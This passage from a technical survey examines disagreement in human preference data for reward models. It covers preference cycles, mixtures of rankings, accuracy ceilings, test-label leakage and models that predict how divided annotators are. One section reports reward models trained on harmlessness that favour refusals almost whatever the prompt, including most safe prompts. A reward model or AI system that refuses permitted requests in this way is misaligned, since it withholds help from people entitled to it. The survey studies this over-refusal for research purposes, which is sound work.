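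*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and its own General Preference Model on each dataset. The General Preference Model predicted every choice correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model was right 50.0% of the time on one dataset and 61.6% to 62.9% on the others. A ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a three-response cycle, so the best possible score on such cycles is 66.7%. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but this fits only the 50.0% result, since the others were close to that maximum.

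The General Preference Model can represent cycles because it gives each response a position instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the positions are like points on a clock face, and a response beats any other less than half a turn ahead of it. With A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model if all the positions lie on a straight line that doesn't pass through the centre.

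One clock face can't represent every pattern. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also built cycles from UltraFeedback by switching criteria, and in a second dataset added a fourth response that beats the other three. The two-dimensional version of the General Preference Model failed to learn the cyclic part. This may be because the fourth response can only beat the other three if they are all in the half-turn ahead of it, and three responses that form a cycle never fit in one half of the clock. A model with more dimensions can add the results from several clock faces.

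The models in this experiment first learned to pick the dominant response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and only then learned the cycle. Three of the six pairs include the dominant response, so a model that gets those right and guesses on the rest scores 75%. A developer who sees high overall accuracy could therefore miss a cycle among the less popular responses.

The perfect scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because the test pairs for the General Preference Model came from the dataset it had trained on, and every set of responses in that dataset formed a cycle. The result shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that it can distinguish real cycles from noise in ordinary preference data.

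### Several rankings behind pooled choices

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the cycles in language models' choices could come from combining several consistent rankings. They asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, about the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The other two asked which of two jokes was funnier and, in dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine, which of two people a runaway car should hit. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options.

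The researchers looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of the other two win rates. The condition fails if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, although the majority choices still follow the ranking A, B, C.

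In nearly all cases, the models violated the condition more than one set of scores with independent random errors would allow. The excess remained when the researchers held prompt wording and presentation order fixed, so those factors didn't explain it. With both fixed, the average shortfall in the moral task was 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points larger than expected by chance, depending on the model.

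Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the average shortfall also includes violations that aren't cycles, like the 70–70–60 pattern, so it doesn't measure the share of triads that are cyclic.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each comparison, the mixture draws one set at random, with some sets more likely than others, and then chooses by those scores or occasionally by a coin flip. They reported an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the mixture always draws the same set and higher if it draws from several. In the moral task, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the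 mixture usually predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single set of scores did.

Several rankings can't be the whole explanation, however. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity in the moral task even though the researchers found only one ranking behind its choices. They also found one ranking behind OLMo 3 7B's judgments of half-lives, but the excess shortfall was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

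An extra ranking doesn't necessarily represent a different set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is 19th. The task is factual, so this is plainly a recurring mistake. A second ranking in a moral task is harder to interpret because there is no correct answer to check it against.

The researchers also applied the mixture to human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favours children and pregnant women. The second (26%) favours law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, and the third has the remaining 15%. The effective number of rankings is about 2.6.

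This is evidence that pooled moral choices can hide different outlooks, but it doesn't show that people's majority choices form cycles. If 59% of the votes followed one ranking without error, the majority would follow it on every pair, so a cycle could arise only where people who favour that ranking are unsure. The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, so they don't show whether each person holds one outlook or switches between outlooks.

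### What it would take to find cycles beyond noise

If a developer did collect labels on all three pairs in each triad, each from a different person, noise alone would make about 17% of triads cyclic. This baseline comes from applying the (1 − a)/2 formula to Safe RLHF's 66.5% agreement on harmlessness.

Even a real collective cycle would be hard to detect with one label per pair. Suppose a third of the population holds each of the rankings in the wasps' nest example, so two-thirds choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Single labels from different people would form a cycle 33% of the time. Two people would agree on 56% of the pairs, and at that level of agreement the noise formula would predict cycles 22% of the time without any collective cycle.

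If a tenth of a dataset's triads were like this and the rest matched the 17% baseline, the overall cycle rate would exceed the formula's prediction by only about one percentage point. The study would need nearly 5,000 complete triads to distinguish that difference from chance. The formula can also be wrong by more than a point when some pairs are easier to judge than others.

A better study would collect many labels on fewer triads. With 100 people per pair, a two-thirds majority has a margin of error of about 9 points, so all three majorities in the example would be clearly above half. Distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split would take nearly 400 people per pair. Annotators should make each choice separately instead of ranking the responses in a list.

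The same people should judge all three pairs, and do so again several days later. If no individual's choices form a cycle but the majority choices do, the cycle comes from combining people. If individuals repeat the same cycle, it probably comes from how they combine criteria. Asking them to rate harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness separately, after the overall choices, would help identify which criteria conflict.

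With 200 prompts, three responses per prompt, 100 people per pair of responses and two sessions, the study would need 120,000 labels. At 50 cents a label, the rate implied by Ghafouri and colleagues' cost estimate, it would cost $60,000. To estimate how common cycles are, the prompts should be a random sample of those in a preference dataset. Choosing responses that are harmful in different ways would reveal more cycles but overstate their rate, for the same reason that PluriHarms overstates disagreement.

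Researchers could also look for cyclic patterns too weak to reverse a majority. Singh and Davidov split a set of preferences into a part that scores can explain and a remaining cyclic part. For three responses, their method amounts to adding the log odds around the circle and dividing by three, which gives zero if scores fully explain the preferences. For the 70–70–60 pattern, the cyclic part is about 0.43, slightly larger than the gap of 0.42 between neighbouring scores. The majorities still follow a ranking because, when the gaps between scores are equal, they form a cycle only if the cyclic part is more than twice the gap.

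Using only three responses per prompt also keeps the result easy to interpret. With four or more, the cyclic triads overlap. Singh and Davidov show that a cycle among three responses can be rewritten as a combination of cycles that involve a fourth. Ten responses form 120 triads but only 36 independent cyclic patterns, so a high count of cyclic triads may come from a few underlying conflicts.

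## How disagreement limits reward-model accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. If annotators disagree, no model can be right every time, because some labels record a choice that most other annotators wouldn't make. The highest accuracy any model could reach, called the accuracy ceiling, depends on how common disagreement is and how it is spread across the comparisons. An agreement rate alone therefore gives only a range for the ceiling.

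### Deriving the ceiling

Take one comparison and let m be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response, so that m is between 0.5 and 1. Two random annotators agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

When a reward model predicts the label of a randomly chosen annotator, without information about which annotator was chosen, it is most accurate if it picks the response that most annotators prefer. If a fraction m of annotators prefer that response, the model's expected accuracy on the comparison is at most m. This ceiling exceeds the probability that two random annotators agree by (1 − m)(2m − 1), which is zero only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split. For example, if 75% of annotators prefer one response, two random annotators agree 62.5% of the time, but a model can be right 75% of the time.

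The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of m over its comparisons. It is lowest, for a given average agreement a, when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. The ceiling then equals a. It is highest when every comparison has the same majority, and solving the formula above for m gives

highest ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Real datasets fall between these extremes. If half the comparisons have a 90% majority and half have a 60% majority, two annotators agree 67% of the time and the accuracy ceiling is 75%. At that agreement rate, the ceiling can be anywhere from 67% to 79%.

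| Comparisons | Agreement | Lowest ceiling | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 69.00% | 69% | 81% |
| Safe RLHF, harmlessness | 66.53% | 67% | 79% |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | 61.65% | 62% | 74% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 62.39% | 62% | 75% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 60.91% | 61% | 73% |

The ranges for harmlessness and helpfulness differ by only one to three points at either end. The width of each range, about 12 points, matters more, and collecting several labels per comparison would narrow it.

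Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on 63% of the HH-RLHF comparisons they checked. The best possible predictor of the crowdworkers' labels must therefore be right on at least 63% of those comparisons, because the researchers' choices already are. The formula would also give an upper limit of 75%, but that limit doesn't follow here because the formula assumes that both annotators come from the same pool. If all crowdworkers agreed with each other, all researchers agreed with each other, and the two groups disagreed on 37% of comparisons, agreement between the groups would still be 63%, but a model could predict the crowdworkers' labels perfectly.

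### Why a model can beat the human agreement rate

Researchers often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show that a model can exceed this supposed limit, and noted that many real systems already had.

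The agreement rate measures how often one annotator's choice matches another's. A model trained on many people's labels can exceed this rate because it doesn't have to reproduce any one annotator's minority views or careless choices. Suppose that in every comparison, 75% of annotators prefer the same response. Two annotators then agree 62.5% of the time. A model that picks the majority's response on 75% of comparisons also matches an annotator's label 62.5% of the time, and a model that picks it on 90% of comparisons matches 70% of the time.

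In a check of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels. The model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the researchers. The sample is too small for a slight difference to mean much on its own, but the same model scored 86% on Anthropic's earlier test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where the average human score was 75%.

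The model was also confidently wrong on a few items in that test. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The researchers preferred a response that admitted not knowing, because the other contained subtle errors, but the model scored the detailed, inaccurate answer much higher. Learning from many people's labels removes individual mistakes but not shared ones, and crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts, so their labels would have done little to correct this error.

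### The ceiling depends on whose answer the model predicts

A developer can raise the accuracy ceiling without changing the reward model by testing the model against majority votes instead of single labels. The table gives the ceiling for two invented datasets, each with 62.5% agreement.

| The model has to predict | 75% majority on every comparison | A quarter unanimous, the rest evenly split |
|---|---|---|
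| One random annotator | 75% | 62.5% |
| The majority of three | 84% | 62.5% |
| The majority of five | 90% | 62.5% |
| The majority of a very large panel | Nearly 100% | 62.5% |

Larger panels make the majority easier to predict only if people lean one way.

The maximum accuracy against an expert's labels could be close to 100% if the expert is consistent. But a model trained on other people's choices will learn their standard. In the DICES safety conversations, the crowd majority differed from the expert label 34% of the time, so a model that perfectly predicted the majority label would match the expert only 66% of the time.

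The stability of a person's answers limits how accurately a model can predict them. On the kidney-allocation pair that split participants 53 to 47, a model that wasn't told who was answering could be right at most 53% of the time. A model given each participant's usual answer could be right about 86% of the time, which was the average response stability on that pair. That figure slightly overstates the limit, because even someone who answers at random will appear to have a usual answer.

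The higher personal ceiling may be one reason why Keswani and colleagues' personal models made fewer errors than their pooled one. But each personal model was also trained on 80% of one participant's answers, while the pooled model was trained on 50% of everyone's. The personal ceiling is probably also higher for judgments that don't involve kidney patients. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset but one, and that one contained many low-quality labels.

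Estimates of the accuracy ceiling based on only a few labels per comparison tend to be too high, because small groups of annotators often agree more than the population does. If the population is evenly split on a comparison, the ceiling is 50%, but the more popular answer among five annotators gets 69% of the votes on average.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels for text, avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. It estimates the ceiling from the first group's labels and tests the model on the second group's. As a check, it takes the best prediction from the first group's labels and scores it on the second group's. If that score matches the calculated ceiling, the estimate is probably sound. This method doesn't work on preference datasets with only one label per comparison, such as HH-RLHF.

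### What cycles cost

A reward model that gives each response one score can match at most two of the three choices in a cyclic triad. If 10% of the triads in a test set are cyclic and no two triads share a comparison, the model must get at least one label in 30 wrong, which lowers its maximum accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

The loss in accuracy is smaller if cyclic triads overlap, because one mispredicted comparison can account for many cycles. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a person's choices match a ranking of 102 objects on every pair but one, and that one pair creates 100 cyclic triads. The ranking would mispredict only that one choice out of 5,151.

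The 3.3 points also can't simply be subtracted from the disagreement ceiling. Suppose annotators share one ranking but get each choice wrong 20% of the time, so the ceiling is 80%. This noise will make 16% of their triads cyclic, which would appear as a 5.3-point loss in accuracy. The labels that the model misses in those cycles are already among the 20% that are wrong, and even a model that could represent cycles wouldn't predict these cycles. Subtracting 5.3 points from the ceiling would therefore count the same errors twice.

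Cycles lower the accuracy ceiling further only if they exist in people's underlying preferences. In the wasps' nest example, where each majority is two-thirds, a model that can represent the cycle would be right 66.7% of the time. A model with one score per response has to go against one of the majorities, so its accuracy falls to 55.6%. In general, each such triad lowers accuracy on its comparisons by (2m − 1)/3, where m is the smallest of the three majorities. If a tenth of all triads were like the wasps' nest, overall accuracy would fall by 1.1 points. It would fall by the full 3.3 points only if everybody gave the same circular answers in those triads.

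Using scores to represent preferences lowers measured accuracy on HH-RLHF by close to zero, whatever people's preferences are like, because a typical context has only two responses and scores can always put the chosen one first. The problem appears later, when a developer uses the scores to choose among many drafts or to train an assistant, and the reward model has to rank responses that nobody compared.

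*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* provides some indirect evidence of how much preference cycles limit accuracy by comparing ordinary reward models with its General Preference Model on RewardBench, a standard test. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the ordinary reward model scored 91.5% on the safety questions, and versions of the General Preference Model scored 90.7% to 91.6%. With a smaller base model, the ordinary reward model was slightly ahead on safety. Averaged across all topics, the General Preference Model did better, by up to 1.3 points with the larger base model and up to 7.4 with the smaller one. But RewardBench compares one preferred response with one rejected response, so the gain is more likely to come from the model's extra flexibility than from cycles in the data.

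### Accuracies that reward models have reached

Dai and colleagues report accuracy separately for helpfulness and harmlessness on the Safe RLHF data. They trained a new pair of models in each of three rounds of data collection, then a "unified" pair on equal amounts of data from all three rounds.

| Test data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 78.13% | 74.47% |
| Round 2 | 75.73% | 76.07% |
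| Round 3 | 77.32% | 74.17% |
| All rounds, unified models | 73.95% | 70.44% |
| Agreement between annotators | 69.00% | 66.53% |
| Range for the ceiling | 69–81% | 67–79% |

All eight accuracies are above the human agreement rate and below the highest possible ceiling. One model reached 70.4% on harmlessness, so the ceiling there is at least that high, apart from sampling error, and the comparisons aren't simply a mixture of unanimous and evenly split pairs. Even at the highest possible ceiling, a better model could gain at most about 8 points on harmlessness and 7 on helpfulness.

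Models may have less room to improve in individual rounds, where the best ones were within 3 points of the top of the range. But Dai and colleagues don't report agreement rates by round, and if annotators found the pairs in one round easier, the accuracy ceiling for that round would have been higher.

Helpfulness was easier to predict in two rounds and harmlessness in one, where the difference was a third of a point. The unified models differ in accuracy by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 2.5-point gap in annotator agreement. This fits a small difference in how consistently people judge the two criteria. But the comparison is confounded, because the harmlessness model also learned from labels marking single responses as safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model had no equivalent labels.

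The results for HH-RLHF come from different models and can't be compared as closely. Zhu and colleagues got 63.74% accuracy on its harmlessness pairs before cleaning the data, and Yeh and colleagues got 72% on the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was somewhat higher on the first turn of a conversation and nearly constant after that. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Such pairs are probably close in quality, so annotators would disagree more. But good responses were also rarer in the training data, so the model may have learned less about them.

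These reward models date from 2022 to 2024. A stronger language model should identify the popular response more often, which matters most where accuracy is still well below the ceiling. It can't raise the ceiling itself, which depends on the annotators.

In a more recent test, Zhang and colleagues scored reward models on every individual label in MultiPref rather than on majority votes. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained on MultiPref was right 66.3% of the time. Two leading reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 65.1% and 63.8%. Size wasn't enough to overcome the disagreement in this dataset. But the two larger models had learned from other data, so they may also have been slightly worse at predicting these annotators.

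A few points of reward-model accuracy may make little difference to how well the trained assistant performs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that the two often correlate poorly. One reason is that accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm in training and others do a lot. The paper's alternative measures give more weight to harmful errors and usually predict performance better, though the correlation can still be weak. By this standard, an error on a pair that divides annotators evenly may be much less serious than one on a pair that nearly everyone finds easy.

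### Why safety benchmarks give higher scores

One 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 91.5% on RewardBench's safety questions, while another of the same size predicted 66.3% of the labels in MultiPref. The two tests measure different things. A curated benchmark has an intended answer to every question, so the maximum achievable accuracy is close to 100%. Its safety questions often offer a choice between a refusal and a harmful answer. Annotators of a red-teaming dataset may have to choose between two harmful answers, or between a harmful answer and nonsense, with no intended answer.

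A model can also do well on a safety benchmark by learning one simple habit. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, some on only the helpfulness comparisons, some on only the harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. The table gives average scores for the models trained only on harmlessness.

| Test | Correct answer | Score |
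|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refuse | 98.67% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 5.76% |
| Safety pairs where refusal is right | Refuse | 97.39% |
| Safety pairs where answering is right | Answer | 11.56% |

With the two parts of XSTest weighted equally, these models would average 52%, about the same as guessing. They had learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the prompt. They would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark containing only prompts that a model should refuse, even though annotators often disagreed on the labels used to train them.

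The same pattern appeared on ordinary requests. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the harmlessness models preferred the better response only 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness models and 88% for the models trained on both. Bai and colleagues also found in 2022 that preference models trained on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other. Improving accuracy on one criterion can therefore directly lower accuracy on the other, which an average score may hide.

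Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both criteria makes them interfere with each other. On the safety tests, the combined models correctly answered only 62% of the questions that at least one specialised model had answered correctly. This comparison is demanding because when two specialised models disagree, one of them is right almost by definition, so a combined model would need to be right nearly every time to match them. Model size may also matter. All 54 models were small versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models got better at both criteria at once.

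### Accuracy above the ceiling

A model can't reliably predict random choices, so a score above the highest possible ceiling means something is wrong with the comparison. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* therefore bars researchers from claiming superhuman performance when a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error. They must instead look for an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or a mismatch between the two measurements.

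Leakage is a particular risk in HH-RLHF because workers continued each conversation from the response they had picked. The text of each later comparison therefore includes the response chosen in the one before it. If a developer splits the data by comparison instead of by conversation, the model may be trained on a later comparison and tested on an earlier one, and it may then score the chosen response higher because that response was in its training data.

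A model can also exploit clues to who the annotator was. About 20 people produced 80% of HH-RLHF, and they wrote the users' messages as well as choosing the responses. A model might learn to recognize a worker from the style of a message and predict what that worker usually prefers. Its accuracy would then be limited by how consistently each worker answers, and it might not carry over to other people.

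*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) provides a real example from medicine. It tested models that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. On one collection, the models exceeded the usual rate of agreement between experts, which the paper explains by saying they had learned to reproduce the judgment of the single team that labelled the recordings. On a related collection, they only approached the upper end of the 82% to 88% agreement found among human raters. The first result alone doesn't prove the paper's explanation, because a model can exceed the agreement rate without learning one team's habits.

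A reward model can exceed the accuracy ceiling implied by annotator agreement if its test set is easier than the sample used to measure agreement. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the harmlessness model correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe. If the 81.68% agreement on such labels in BeaverTails applied here, accuracy could be at most 90%. That agreement rate probably did not apply, because the responses came from a different project and many may have been clear cases. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to expose the assistant's weaknesses, and accuracy dropped to about 85%.

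The same problem could affect Anthropic's 63% agreement figure, since Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample. If those comparisons were unusually hard for people, agreement on the rest of HH-RLHF was higher, and so was the limit on reward-model accuracy.

### Models that predict disagreement

An ordinary reward model doesn't separately measure how divided people are. A small gap between two scores could mean that annotators disagree or that the model can't predict which response they prefer. A large gap isn't a reliable sign of agreement either. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed. The average was about as high on pairs that divided annotators, and it was still 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

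Zhang and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The average represents how good people find the response, and the variance represents how much they disagree. The model uses the distribution of the difference between two responses' scores to calculate the probability of each label. A difference of less than 0.5 points counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and variances so that these probabilities match the annotators' labels.

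The "detection" score in the table measures how well the model picks out divisive pairs, meaning those on which annotators had significant and opposing preferences. The score is the chance that the model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
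|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier average-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New average-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Model that predicts the spread of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model detected divisive pairs better than the Bradley–Terry models did, and its accuracy was about the same. In theory, there was no reason to expect a gain in accuracy, because knowing that opinion is evenly split doesn't help predict which side the next annotator will take. Detecting divisive pairs is useful when a developer can treat them differently. In the invented dataset with a quarter of comparisons unanimous and the rest evenly split, a model that detected the even splits and made no prediction on them could be right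 every time on the remaining quarter.

Detection scores of 0.615 and 0.648 mean that the models pick the wrong pair as more divisive more than a third of the time when shown one pair that divides annotators and one they agree on. A developer who removed every pair flagged this way would lose many ordinary comparisons and keep many disputed ones.

Other methods give the model more information about each choice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on both which response annotators preferred and how strongly they preferred it. The paper reports that the resulting probabilities match people's choices better and that predictions are less confident on subtle pairs. Anthropic's workers also recorded the strength of their preferences, so a developer with access to those ratings could apply the method without paying for new labels.

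*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who chose each response as the training label. If 60% chose A, the model learns to predict 60% instead of treating A as correct. This method needs several annotators per pair. The paper's experiments use MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other general datasets. None is dedicated to harmlessness, although MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

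Zhang and colleagues also used their model that predicts ratings to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. For 21 of the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive, some of the assistants under test had complied and others had refused. WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time, so an assistant that consistently refused such requests would have lost points on questions where people disagree.
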